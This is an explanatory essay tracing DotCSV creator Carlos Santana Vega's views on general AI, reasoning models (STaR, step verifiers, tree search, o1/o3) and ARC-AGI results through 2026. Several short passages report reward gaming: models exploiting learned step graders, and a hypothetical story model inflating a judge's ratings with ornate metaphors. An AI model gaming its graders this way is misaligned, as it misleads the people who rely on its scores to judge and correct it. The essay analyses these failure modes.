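# Carlos Santana Vega (DotCSV) on artificial general intelligence and when it might arrive

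## Who Carlos Santana Vega is and how he defined general AI before ChatGPT

Carlos Santana Vega (Las Palmas de Gran Canaria, 1992) is a Spanish teacher and science communicator who explains artificial intelligence on DotCSV, a YouTube channel he started in 2017. It now has more than 900,000 followers. In November 2026 he gave a talk on the future of AI at the University of Murcia to more than 300 students and people from the digital sector. The university's notice, *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves* (2026), ranks him among the leading popularisers of AI in Spanish.

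Santana has returned over the years to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can learn and carry out the wide range of intellectual tasks a person can. People disagree about how wide that range has to be and how well the machine has to perform across it, so two people who both call AGI "near" may mean quite different machines. He gave his own definition in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, in an interview with Jot Down Kids, a Spanish magazine for young readers.

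By then he had been making videos for about five years. He had studied computer engineering and business administration at the University of Las Palmas and then taken a master's in data science at Helsinki, according to Górriz (2026) in *Carlos Santana*, an interview for the newspaper Castellón Plaza. The channel's name is a pun on his initials, CSV, and .csv, a file format analysts often use for tables. His YouTube profile still carries the channel's original promise to explain how "the next industrial revolution" works. That is a large claim about the economy, but AI could justify it without ever becoming general, just as steam engines changed the economy even though they could only turn wheels and push pistons.

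Around 2021 he was also the first guest on *Cuidado con las macros ocultas* ("Beware of hidden macros"), a podcast from the Castellón technology company Cuatroochenta. Its launch notice lists AI among the topics of the first episodes and frames it as a management question about which business functions could use it. The notice has nothing on general AI, so the 2022 interview is a much better guide to what he thought before ChatGPT.

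ChatGPT is built on a language model, a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text. A neural network is a very large formula with many adjustable numbers. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. The training procedure then adjusts the numbers so that the piece that actually came next would get a slightly higher probability.

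Santana used school mathematics to explain the nudging to his young readers. He told them that a derivative measures how much one quantity changes when you change another, such as how much your final mark would rise if you studied maths for an extra hour a day. Training uses the same idea to work out whether slightly raising a number in the network would make the prediction better or worse. After training on enough text, the model can write by predicting a piece, adding it to the text so far, and predicting again. It produces translations, answers and computer code in this way.

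### Cats, dogs and dragons

When the interviewer asked him about strong AI (*IA fuerte*), the term he used in 2022 for what he and others now mostly discuss as AGI, Santana began with existing AI systems. He said they were very good at solving tasks, but only very specific ones. This is called weak or narrow AI. An AI trained to sort pictures of dogs from pictures of cats will do that well, but it can't sort dragons from dinosaurs. It has learned whatever patterns separate the two kinds of picture it was trained on, and "dog" and "cat" are the only answers it can give.

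He then turned to people, who can learn a language, breathe, cook a meal, finish the day's Wordle and do much more. He was impressed that a single brain can learn all this in one lifetime, although breathing doesn't have to be learned. That versatility is the goal of strong AI.

Under this definition, the machine has to cover many tasks, and a single system has to be able to learn them. A phone with a thousand narrow apps would meet the first condition but fail the second, because no single system in it has learned to do what all the apps do. The dragons matter for the same reason. The classifier does only a few things, but its bigger failing is that it can't adapt when someone changes what those things are.

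Learning is also central to how he defines AI in general. In the 2022 interview, he defined AI as the ability of machines to do tasks that humans associate with intelligence, and machine learning as the part of the field in which machines acquire that ability from data, without being explicitly programmed. He gave Górriz almost the same definition in 2026, with face recognition as the example. Programmers used to work out the logic by which we recognise a face and write it as code, whereas a learning system finds the defining patterns itself. By this reasoning, strong AI is what you would have if that kind of learning were no longer limited to one task at a time.

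Santana had probably made this distinction before 2022. In one of his introductory videos, he divides AI into a weak kind, such as a robot that can only walk, and a strong kind that can handle problems from different domains, according to Video Highlight's machine-made summary, *¿Qué es el Machine Learning?¿Y Deep Learning?* The summary gives no date, but the video's description lists a Google Pixel 2 XL, a phone from 2017, among his equipment, so the video probably comes from the channel's early years. The summary can't be trusted for his wording, but the idea matches what he told the magazine.

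His definition sets no standard of performance. A teaching text from CATEDU, the Aragonese government's centre for educational technology, describes strong AI as matching or exceeding human intelligence over a wide range of tasks. Santana required only versatility. He did not say how well the machine had to cook, for example, or how many tasks would be enough. That is reasonable for a children's magazine, but it makes the arrival of strong AI hard to date, because two people could accept his description and still disagree about whether a particular system met it.

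Santana called strong AI a much-desired goal that people were working on, but he gave no year or odds for its arrival. He was similarly careful about quantum computing, which came up in the same conversation. He said nobody knew whether it would deliver its promised speed-ups or whether AI would be among the problems it speeds up, and that predicting the revolution that might follow was even more uncertain.

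### Intelligence without consciousness

Asked next whether we will ever see a conscious AI, Santana said it was "quite improbable", though he was used to AI surprising him. He said that recent progress had been spectacular and had achieved things people thought impossible, but that it was not leading towards artificial consciousness. "Intelligence and consciousness are very different things," he said. He also asked how we could tell if somebody did create a conscious AI.

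These two separate arguments are a little in tension. The first is that the field is getting better at something other than consciousness, and the second is that we may have no way of recognising a conscious machine. But if we can't recognise one, it is hard to be sure that the field isn't heading towards one. Santana could fairly answer that engineers train these systems to perform tasks, and that nobody has shown why consciousness should arise as a by-product. That is a reason to expect it less, but he still had no way to check his judgement that it was "quite improbable", which may be why he also warned that AI often surprised him.

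He did not explain why the two things are so different, but an earlier answer helps explain it. When the interviewer asked whether machine learning teaches us how people think, he compared neural networks to aeroplanes. Birds inspired the aeroplane, but the two fly in very different ways. Similarly, researchers borrowed ideas from the brain without building anything that works much like one. If that is right, a machine could come to do much of what a brain does in a different way, and there would be no particular reason for it to share the brain's other properties, such as having experiences. Santana didn't take the comparison that far himself, but this extension fits his position well.

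His taste in films does too. Asked which fiction treats AI most believably, he chose *Her* and the *Black Mirror* episode "Be Right Back", in both of which people form emotional bonds with artificial companions. He thought voice assistants had improved so much that we would soon see closer and closer relationships between humans and machines. This is about the closest the interview comes to a dated forecast, and it requires only that the machine talk convincingly, not that it feel anything. His question about how we could tell whether a machine feels anything became a news story within weeks, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine claimed that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient and Google denied it, as The Conversation's *Is Google's LaMDA conscious?* recounts.

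Ediciones ENI's *Machine Learning*, a programming textbook in Spanish, treats general AI and strong AI as the same thing and says that such a machine would have emotions as well as advanced reasoning, which would let it "learn to learn". Under that definition, Santana's two answers would conflict if having emotions requires consciousness, because he would be describing strong AI both as a goal under active work and as quite improbable. If the test is versatility, the two answers are consistent, since a machine could learn everything from cooking to Wordle without being conscious.

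Defining AGI by versatility also has a practical advantage, because people can test versatility by giving a system new tasks and seeing how it handles them. They may disagree about which tasks to choose and where to set the pass mark, but they would be arguing about things they can observe. If AGI had to be conscious, no task result could settle whether it had arrived. We would have to determine whether the system was conscious, which Santana thought we might have no way to do.

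The same textbook warns against confusing "general" AI with "generalist" AI, meaning generic models that people can use in many situations. For Ediciones ENI the two differ in kind, since a generalist model is still a tool without feelings. On Santana's definition they seem to differ more in degree, because a model that handles ten kinds of task and can learn an eleventh has moved some way from the cat-and-dog classifier towards the single brain, whether or not it feels anything.

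According to Video Highlight's summary, the early video on his channel distinguished imitating intelligent behaviour from understanding, using the example that programming a robotic arm's movements does not make the arm intelligent. The arm is an easy case because a human did all the thinking. A system that has learned its behaviour from data is harder to dismiss, but someone could still call it a versatile imitator. Versatility alone doesn't settle whether strong AI must understand what it is doing, and in 2022 he did not address that question.

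### Fluent language, sooner than he expected

AI's use of language had amazed Santana more than anything else he had seen it do. He had not expected machines to master language in the short term. Then, from one year to the next, systems that struggled to put more than five words together coherently gave way to language models that wrote paragraph after paragraph in several languages, more eloquently than many people.

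The speed surprised him, but he had already seen the field's importance. The interviewer reminded him that he had said in one of his videos that the next great revolution would be in language processing. He reasoned that everybody communicates through language, so a machine that can handle it gives people a new way to work with almost anything. He imagined editing his videos without touching the mouse, by telling the software to cut ten seconds or turn up the volume on track three.

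Partway through the interview, he asked readers to go back to the third question and say whether they had noticed that an AI had written the answer. Counting from the top, the third question is whether we already live surrounded by AI. The answer says we do, gives voice assistants, translation apps and film and music recommendations as examples, and adds that AI is playing a growing part in medicine, transport and farming. Because a language model wrote it, this answer is not evidence of what Santana thought. It doesn't discuss strong AI or consciousness, so his answers on those subjects are still his own.

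The trick proves little as a test of machine writing, because it was a single short answer on a subject where almost anyone would say the same things, and the readers had no reason to be suspicious. But it fits awkwardly with his description of the AI of the day as good at very specific tasks, such as telling cats from dogs. The system had filled in for him in a magazine interview, and by his own account models of its type could also write in several languages. Whether the language models of 2022 were just an unusually impressive form of narrow AI depends on whether producing language is one task or a great many, since so much of what people do involves language. If it is many, his distinction was already becoming less clear. He praised the models in one answer and defined strong AI in another, but did not connect the two.

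His surprise is some evidence about timing, though he did not use it that way. He followed the field for a living and still misjudged how soon a major ability would arrive. (In 2026 he would tell Górriz that humans in general are rather limited at predicting the future.) He brought up his habit of being surprised only in the part of the interview about consciousness, where it has less force because he believed progress was not heading in that direction at all. If the episode should have made him less sure of anything, it was how far off strong AI might be, since he defined strong AI by its abilities and fluent language is one of them. He had given no estimate of when strong AI would arrive.

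## The route he described from chatbots to reasoning models, 2023 to 2024

In his 2023 video "Pasado, Presente y Futuro de la IA" ("Past, present and future of AI"), Santana connected language models to general AI. He divided the recent history of deep learning, which is machine learning with large neural networks, into three stages and ended with general AI. ChatTube's *The Evolution of AI*, a machine-generated summary of the video, is a guide to the order of his ideas but not to his wording.

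In Deep Learning 1.0, about ten years earlier, people labelled examples by hand and a network learned one task from them, such as telling cats from dogs. Labelling is slow, so researchers began taking networks that had already learned a related task and training them a little more on the new task, which needed far fewer labels.

In Deep Learning 2.0, a network first learns from data that nobody has labelled. Language models learn this way because the next word of a text serves as the label. Developers can then adapt the resulting model to many tasks. Santana's examples were OpenAI's GPT language models and the image generator Stable Diffusion. ChatTube's summary describes the data for this stage as unlabelled around minute four but as labelled around minute twelve. The earlier description matches how developers train such models. The later one probably misreports a contrast with the third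 stage, since Deep Learning 2.0 still depends on data that people produced.

Deep Learning 3.0 was the stage to come, in which systems learn by reinforcement, or trial and error with a reward for success. Santana's main example was AlphaZero, a program from Google's DeepMind that learned Go and chess without seeing any human games. He also discussed robots that practise in simulation before moving to the real world, and suggested that the method might one day help AI produce mathematical theories and solve new problems. The summary describes this as training "without data", which is a bit imprecise, because AlphaZero made its own data by playing itself. It could learn from those games only because the rules of Go and chess determine who has won.

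He brought up general AI at the very end, around minute 26, as where these developments seemed to be heading. The summary gives no date for its arrival. Deep Learning 2.0 had already supplied much of the versatility he asked of strong AI in 2022, but its models learned from what people had already written or drawn. He probably expected the third stage to lead to general AI because reinforcement learning could in principle find things that nobody had written down.

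He thought Gemini, a Google model then in development, might begin the transition. The same year, Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, reported on an open letter calling for a six-month halt to the development of more powerful AI. ChatTube's summary covers where the technology was going, but not the letter or whether anyone should slow development.

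In 2024, before any reasoning model came out, Santana made a video on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles speech and images as well as text. Video Highlight's *GPT4o* reproduces the channel's description of this mix of media as OpenAI's big bet for future models such as GPT-5. In September, OpenAI released an early version of o1, and the emphasis moved to reasoning.

### Turning time into better answers

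In his video on o1, "Camino a las IAs con razonamiento sobrehumano" ("The road to AIs with superhuman reasoning"), Santana defined reasoning as the ability to turn thinking time into better results, according to Video Highlight's summary of the same title, which is also machine-made. You can test a machine for this by giving it more time and seeing whether its answers improve. However, the definition is broad enough to include a program that opens a padlock by trying every combination, which also does better with more time but which few people would call reasoning.

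Earlier GPT models did badly by this standard because they began answering immediately, however hard the question was. A language model does roughly the same amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, so if it has to give its answer in the first word, it does about as much calculation for a riddle as for a question about the capital of France.

The first remedy was to tell the model to think step by step. It then writes out a chain of thought, and because it predicts each new piece of text from all the text so far, the written steps affect the final answer. How much this helps depends on the model, and it doesn't help if the model can't produce decent steps. *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), one of the two papers Santana built his argument on, tested the method with GPT-J, a small open model. Putting worked reasoning in the prompt raised its score on a multiple-choice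 test of common sense from 20.9% to 36.6%, but on school maths problems only from 3.0% to 3.1%.

### Training on the chains that worked

STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner, is a method for improving a model's reasoning steps. The researchers began with thousands of questions with known answers and about ten examples of written reasoning. GPT-J wrote a chain of thought and an answer for every question. The researchers kept only the chains that ended in the right answer and trained the model on them. The improved model then wrote the next set of chains, and they repeated the process until the scores stopped rising. Each round of training started again from the original GPT-J to keep the model from overfitting to its own earlier output.

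On its own this loop stalls, because the model learns nothing from questions it keeps getting wrong. The researchers therefore gave it the correct answers to those questions as hints and had it write a justification for each. For example, the hint for "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?" is "grocery cart". They then removed the hints and trained the model as if it had found the reasoning unaided.

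On the common-sense test, GPT-J scored 72.5% when trained with STaR and 60.0% when trained to answer directly, without reasoning. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, also trained to answer directly, scored 73.0%. On school maths, GPT-J scored only 10.7% with STaR, compared with 5.8% with direct training.

There is a close link to the third stage of Santana's 2023 story. Suppose each answer earns a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The quantity to maximise is then the expected number of right answers,

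J = Σᵢ E[1(ŷᵢ = yᵢ)],

where yᵢ is the correct answer to question i, ŷᵢ is the model's answer, and the bracket counts 1 when they match. Wrong answers contribute nothing to the direction in which training adjusts the model, so discarding them has much the same effect. Zelikman and colleagues therefore described STaR as an approximation to reinforcement learning. It also resembles something else in the 2023 video, the idea that AI models could improve by training on AI output. STaR adds a filter, without which the model would study its mistakes as diligently as its successes.

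The filter checks only the final answer. With five options, a guess is right a fifth of the time, so some bad reasoning gets through. Zelikman and colleagues said that more would get through on questions with only two options, and that filtering it out there was an open problem. They also found that GPT-2, an older and weaker model, could not start the loop even on addition.

*Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025), a survey, describes a successor to STaR called V-STaR, which also uses wrong solutions to train a verifier and improves accuracy by 4% to 17% on common maths and coding tests. *EpiCaR* (2026) still uses the original STaR as a baseline and reports that its gains often come with a large loss of calibration, meaning that the model's confidence becomes a worse guide to whether it is right.

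### Marking every line

Santana then argued that a right answer isn't enough, because wrong reasoning can reach it by chance. He compared a teacher who only grades the exam with one who goes through the working. In an example that is not his, a pupil who simplifies 16/64 by crossing out both sixes gets the correct answer, 1/4. A teacher who sees only the answer will reward the method, even though it fails on almost every other fraction.

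He drew here on an OpenAI paper, *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023). The researchers paid people to label each step of machine-written maths solutions as positive, negative or neutral, which produced a dataset of about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. They mostly showed the labellers solutions that had reached a wrong answer but that their best verifier so far had rated highly, because it could learn the most from those.

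They then trained a verifier to estimate the probability that each step is correct, and multiplied the probabilities to score the whole solution. Longer solutions rightly tend to score lower under this rule. Ten steps that are each 95% likely to be correct score only about 60%, because 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.6.

To test it, they had a model based on GPT-4 write up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 competition-style maths problems. The verifier then picked one solution per problem, and its pick had the right answer 78.2% of the time. It beat both a verifier trained only on final answers and the method of taking the most common answer, and its lead grew as the number of solutions increased.

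Those two verifiers had learned from different data, so the comparison wasn't quite fair. The researchers then ran a smaller comparison in which only the kind of marking differed, using the large verifier in place of human labellers. Step-by-step marking again gave better results at every dataset size. An earlier study by Uesato and colleagues had found little difference between the two methods on easier school maths. Lightman and colleagues attributed that to scale, since the methods also performed similarly in their own results when there were few step labels.

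### Ten attempts and a judge

Santana thought a chatbot could use this set-up. The model could write ten or even a hundred chains of thought instead of one, and a verifier would pick which one the user sees. The model would seem to the user to be thinking for longer, but it would be choosing from more attempts.

As an illustration (again not Santana's), suppose each of ten chains has a 20% chance of being right, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are wrong is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so at least one is right about 89% of the time. But someone still has to identify a correct chain, because one picked at random has only a 20% chance of being right.

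If we add a verifier that approves 90% of right chains and mistakenly approves 10% of wrong ones, then pick at random among the approved chains, the final answer is right about 66% of the time. With a hundred chains, at least one is almost certain to be right, but the final answer's accuracy rises only to about 69% because the verifier also approves more wrong chains. After the first ten or so attempts, nearly all the remaining gain has to come from a better verifier.

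It is also generous to assume that the chains are independent, because they come from one model, and a model that misreads a question once may well misread it every time. If it averages 20% because it always solves a fifth of the questions and never solves the others, ten attempts are no better than one.

Real verifiers can do this job well. Lightman and colleagues report that theirs regularly picked out correct solutions to problems that the model solved only a few percent of the time. But *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that existing step-grading models typically fail on maths harder than the standard datasets. That is a problem for the plan, because a hundred attempts would be most useful on hard problems.

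### From Go to reasoning

Santana ends his argument with AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the world's leading Go players. It first learned from human games and then improved by playing against itself. This makes it a closer parallel to o1 than AlphaZero is, since a language model also starts by learning from what people have produced.

AlphaGo chose its moves with Monte Carlo tree search. Starting from the current position, the program follows the moves that look most promising, adds a new move at the end of that line, and estimates who is winning. It then uses the estimate to update every move in the line, so that it searches good lines more in the next round. The method works because it searches selectively, as Go has far too many possible moves to explore them all. Video Highlight's summary is wrong that the algorithm explores every possible move.

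Santana applied this to reasoning. The chain of thought so far corresponds to the position on the board, and the next step to a move. His example was a practical problem in which one branch uses a hammer and another twists the lid. The system can explore one branch, then go back and try the other, while a verifier assesses the progress of each, as a teacher would. Given enough computing power, the system might find ways of reasoning that no human taught it, as AlphaGo had found new ways to play.

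The rules of Go determine who won a finished game, so AlphaGo could correct its fallible estimates of unfinished positions by playing millions of games to the end. Most questions have no comparable rule for settling the answer. A step verifier trained on human labels is also a model making fallible predictions, so a search for high scores will eventually find reasoning that scores well but is wrong. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) objects to learned step graders because a model in training can game them in a way that it can't game a direct check of the answer.

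Mathematics is the field most like Go. Zelikman and colleagues mention earlier work on proofs written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check whether a proof is valid. The analogy holds almost completely for these proofs, since each one either passes or fails and the system can try any number of times. Programming is nearly as close a match, although a faulty program can pass an incomplete set of tests. Santana had sound reasons to expect machines to surpass humans in these fields by the same method as AlphaGo.

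A system that reasons superbly about checkable problems becomes general only if the skill carries over to other kinds of problem. AlphaGo was superhuman at Go but could do nothing else, so it was narrow by Santana's 2022 standard. Lightman and colleagues have a little evidence that reasoning skill can carry over. Their verifier, trained on maths solutions, also chose correct answers more often than the answer-only verifier on recent exam questions in chemistry (80.0% against 68.9%) and physics (86.7% against 77.8%). But those questions also have definite answers, and the researchers said it was unknown how broadly their results would hold outside maths. Video Highlight's summary of the o1 video contains no argument about this kind of transfer and does not mention general AI.

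It gives no dated forecast either. The nearest thing is a goal Santana took from Noam Brown, an OpenAI researcher, who wanted future versions to think for hours or days. Santana asked which problems would be worth that cost, and named engineering and research as fields such systems could change. He also said o1's reasoning was still imperfect.

### What was known about o1 and what was conjecture

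OpenAI had announced some of this. Its *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 placed in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and beat the accuracy of people with doctorates on a set of science problems. Primicias' *ChatGPT presenta o1, un modelo de inteligencia artificial que podrá 'razonar' como*, a news report from Ecuador, adds that o1 scored 83% on a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad, compared with 13% for GPT-4o. OpenAI also said it had used large-scale reinforcement learning to teach the model to use its chain of thought productively. Primicias quotes the company as saying that o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one wasn't working.

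The rest was Santana's reconstruction. The channel's description of the video appropriately asks "¿Cómo podrían funcionar?" ("How might they work?"), since OpenAI had not said that o1 descended from STaR, that a step verifier had trained it, or that it chose among many chains. STaR came from Stanford and Google, and Lightman and colleagues had deliberately not used their verifier to train the model that writes the solutions, which is the step that matters most here. Video Highlight's summary presents STaR as o1's inspiration but treats tree search as an open question. Without Santana's own words, we can't tell whether he made the same distinction.

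In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published the training method for its reasoning model R1. In the purest version, DeepSeek rewarded a language model for correct final answers in maths and for code that passed tests, plus a small reward for formatting its output correctly. During training, the model developed long chains of thought, with backtracking and second attempts. DeepSeek had also tried step verifiers and tree search, but reported that neither had worked well enough. Steps were hard to define, models could exploit the verifier, and text has far more possible continuations than a board game has moves.

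DeepSeek's result with R1 supports the broad direction of Santana's account, reinforcement learning on top of a language model, much better than it supports the mechanisms he proposed, though OpenAI may have built o1 differently. The reward in R1's maths training is close to STaR's, a check on the final answer, and a single chain of reasoning can do some of the exploring that he assigned to a tree search. Researchers continued to use step grading and search, however. *MM-PRM* (2025) describes how they replaced expensive human labels by running many continuations from each step and counting how many reach the right answer, and it ranks tree search as the most effective way to produce such labels.

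## Benchmarks, limits and timing, from o3 to late 2026

In his 2024 video on o1, Santana claimed that a reasoning model gives better answers when it has longer to think. OpenAI's December 2024 results for its next model, o3, on a set of puzzles called ARC-AGI are a good check on that claim. A brief search found no comment by Santana on ARC-AGI, o3, R1 or GPT-5.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, created ARC-AGI to test whether a system can work out rules it hasn't seen before. Each puzzle in the original version shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, such as "fill every closed green outline with yellow", and apply it to a new grid. Every puzzle has a different rule, and people find them very easy, as Vakde notes in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*. GPT-4o scored 5%. *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on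 ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), a report from ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the tests, puts o3 at 75.7% within a $10,000 cost limit and at 87.5% with about 172 times as much computing power, a gain of about 1.6 percentage points for each doubling. Santana had suggested that a model that seems to be thinking for longer might really be choosing from more attempts. o3's extra computing power did go into more attempts. It made 1,024 at each puzzle instead of 6, and the published totals work out at about 56,000 pieces of text per attempt in both runs. The larger run cost about $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would solve one for about $5. OpenAI had also trained o3 on some of the public puzzles, so better reasoning may not explain the whole gap with GPT-4o.

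Chollet wrote in the same report that passing ARC-AGI doesn't amount to AGI, and that o3 wasn't AGI yet because it still failed some very easy tasks. In his view, AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for them and hard for AI. They still could in April 2025, when OpenAI released a version of o3 that scored no more than 3% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder set of the same kind of puzzle, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025). ARC-AGI-3, from 2026, replaced the grid puzzles with small games that come without instructions. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 had scored 98.5%, 95.8% and 100% on the three versions, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. Longer thinking still helps, but how much depends on what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that when GPT-6 Astra had to rely on its own notes, its score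 rose from 17.5% at low reasoning effort to 62.7% at the maximum, though it scored 35.2% with reasoning effort set to none. When the set-up preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting.

### Problems without an answer key

In November 2025, Santana was the guest on *Sintonía*, a podcast from DaSCI, an Andalusian research institute for data science and AI. According to DaSCI's *Episode 51* (2025), the episode's web page, he and the hosts discussed whether an "AI winter" was coming, what an alleged bubble in AI funding might lead to, and the next "technical wall" for the field, namely problems whose solutions can't be verified, such as software architecture and creative writing. The page doesn't quote him, so we can't tell how likely he thought a winter was or how hard he thought those problems would be to overcome.

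An AI winter is a period when funding and interest fall sharply because AI hasn't delivered what was promised, as happened in the 1970s and late 1980s. A bubble can burst even if the technology works, because investors may have paid too much for it or expected their money back too soon. Either would probably delay AGI, since the approach Santana described in 2024 uses so much computing power. ARC Prize puts the cost of o3's larger run at $456,000 for 100 puzzles.

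However, less money wouldn't necessarily stop progress. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in that year's ARC-AGI-2 competition scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% for the previous winner, and that the winning systems are open source and can run offline. After a crash, researchers would run fewer and smaller experiments, but that wouldn't in itself show that their methods had stopped working.

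The verification problem is different because more money doesn't directly solve it. Reinforcement learning needs a great many attempts and a verdict on each. Such verdicts are hard to get for software architecture, which is the overall plan of a program, such as which parts it has and how they exchange data. A computer can check in seconds whether a program gives the right results, but a program with a terrible architecture may pass every test. The trouble comes years later, when programmers can't change one part without breaking others. Even then, they see only how their own design turned out and have to guess how the alternatives would have done.

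Readers can judge a short story in minutes, but they disagree, and there is no correct story to compare it with. Developers can train a model to judge stories by predicting readers' ratings. Suppose this judge's errors are typically twice as large as the real differences in quality between stories, and that quality and errors are unrelated and both follow a bell curve. If a language model writes 100 stories and the judge picks the one it rates highest, that story will on average be about 1.1 standard deviations better than a typical one. A perfect judge would get about 1.5 with only ten stories to choose from. Training a model on the judge's scores can be even worse, since the model can learn to raise its scores without writing better stories, for example by filling every story with ornate metaphors if the judge overrates them.

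Chollet had a similar worry about o3. OpenAI hadn't published how it worked, but he guessed that it searched through chains of thought while another model judged them, perhaps much as AlphaZero searches. Santana had suggested something very similar about o1 a few months earlier. Chollet pointed out that an ordinary program can be tested by running it, whereas a chain of thought in plain language depends on the judge, which may make mistakes on unfamiliar problems. That is a serious weakness if the goal is general AI, because a system that can learn new kinds of task will keep meeting unfamiliar problems.

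Some of AI's biggest successes in 2026 came in mathematics, where checking is easiest. In November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked it out with the company's model Claude. AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) reports that the proof comes with formalised arguments, which a computer can check. Checking this way takes no taste or experience, and it works however strange the proof looks to a human. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult maths problems, and 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking test.

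In his 2023 video, Santana suggested that reinforcement learning might one day help AI produce mathematical theories and solve new problems. The results of 2026 fit that suggestion very well, but they are much weaker evidence about architecture or fiction. Even in mathematics, somebody has to decide which questions are worth asking, as Bernhard Riemann did with this one, and a proof checker can't verify that choice. Ars Technica, as quoted by AI Forecast Ledger, was unsure what the new proof tells us, and formal checking won't answer that either.

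Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, expected the same divide. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) suspected that the model would do best where answers are verifiable and would have plenty of problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. He wrote this just after its release and without early access, so it was a guess. OpenAI's own figures fit it only partly. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, well below its scores in maths and hacking. But a lot of ordinary computer work is easy to check, such as whether a form has the right entries, so something else is probably limiting the model as well.

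There are also signs that AI can do well without an automatic checker. AI Forecast Ledger describes a history professor's report that GPT-6.2 Astra identified the creator of an anonymous 1808 sketchbook in 22 minutes and discovered a new archival source. No program exists to check attributions of old sketchbooks, but a historian can read the source and see whether it supports the attribution, which is much easier than finding it. Nobody could use an archival document to confirm that a novel is good.

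Developers may be able to make some of these problems easier to check. For example, they could compare two software architectures by having AI agents add fifty features to each, then measuring how long it takes and how much breaks. That would simulate years of maintenance in a few days, although the fifty features might not resemble what customers later ask for. It's harder to think of a similar test for fiction. The podcast's page also advertises a prediction about the next big shift that will transform programming forever, so Santana and his hosts don't seem to have thought that architecture would keep programming from changing.

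### Extrapolation without a date

Santana has given no known date or range for AGI. His clearest recent comment on the future is in the interview with Górriz, who spoke to him while he was in Castellón in September 2026 and published the conversation in October. Górriz asked how well our natural intelligence was managing the arrival of AI. Santana answered that people are impressive in many ways but rather limited at predicting the future, and that they are much better at adapting and quickly turn novelties into everyday things. He thought people don't really notice how AI is developing or where it will take us. If you extrapolate recent progress to the next few years, he said, you know the world is going to change a great deal.

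Earlier in the interview he had said that "machine learning" now sounds archaic, like "big data", which used to sound like the future and now sounds like 2016. He was talking about vocabulary, but people's sense of what is impressive changes in the same way. In 2022, it amazed him that a machine could write paragraph after paragraph, but four years later hardly anyone would remark on it. People who keep adjusting to the latest model may feel that little has changed since last month, even if the total change over four years is enormous, and this may be part of why they predict badly.

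But extrapolation is also a way of predicting the future, so Santana seems to be relying on something he thinks people are bad at. He probably distrusts people's intuitions more than he distrusts the trend, which would fit his own surprise at how early fluent language models arrived. People have also expected progress too soon. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Instead, the field went through its first AI winter, a period of reduced funding and interest.

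Extrapolating from ARC-AGI-3 scores in early July 2026 would have correctly predicted a large rise, but not how soon it came. When ARC Prize launched the test in March, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%, according to R&D World. By 9 July, GPT-5.6 had reached 7.78%. Extending those two scores to the start of September gives about 11% with a straight line and roughly 30% with a constant monthly growth rate. Claude Opus 5 reached 30% in July, about two weeks after GPT-5.6's score. At the start of September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, or 99.9% with the set-up that preserved its reasoning. This example benefits from hindsight, and scores on another test might have levelled off.

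AGI is harder to date than a test score, because people haven't agreed on what level of ability would count. Suppose that some measure of general ability doubles every d years, and that AGI requires K times today's level. The number of years until it arrives is then

t = d × log₂K.

If ability doubles every year, AGI is 3.3 years away with a K of 10 and about 10 years away with a K of 1,000. Either way, ability will be eight times greater in three years. Santana can therefore be confident that the world will change a great deal without being able to name a year for AGI. His 2022 definition doesn't help determine K, because it requires versatility without specifying how much.

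A stricter definition might not settle the matter either. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. With its earlier reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of the levels in ARC-AGI-3. This surprised ARC Prize, which had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, but it still doesn't claim the model is AGI, because the games have fixed rules and goals and lack the complexity of the real world.

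The trend could also stop if funding collapsed, or if progress slowed once AI had solved most of the problems that are easy to check. Santana had discussed both possibilities on the podcast ten months before he spoke to Górriz. He may have decided that neither was likely to matter much in the next few years, or may have been speaking loosely in a general interview.

On 12 November 2026, he gave his talk in Murcia, titled "The future of AI: beyond the hype", which is nearly the title of the podcast episode from a year before. *Carlos Santana (DotCSV) explica en la Universidad de Murcia las claves* reports that he traced AI's path from systems that generate images, video, music and text to a technology that is everywhere, and discussed how it would keep advancing and what this would mean for society. He encouraged the audience to separate current promises from the technology's real potential.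 The notice mentions no date for AGI, but it is a short account of an event with several speakers and may have left one out. Even if the title is sceptical, it is compatible with what he told Górriz, because he could doubt a company's promise of AGI by a particular year and still believe that most people underestimate what is coming.

The headline of the October interview is his more modest prediction that AI will make technology much friendlier and more accessible. He had wanted something like this in 2022, when he imagined editing his videos by telling the software what to cut. A model that understands speech and can operate a video editor would be enough for that, even if it couldn't learn unrelated skills such as cooking.
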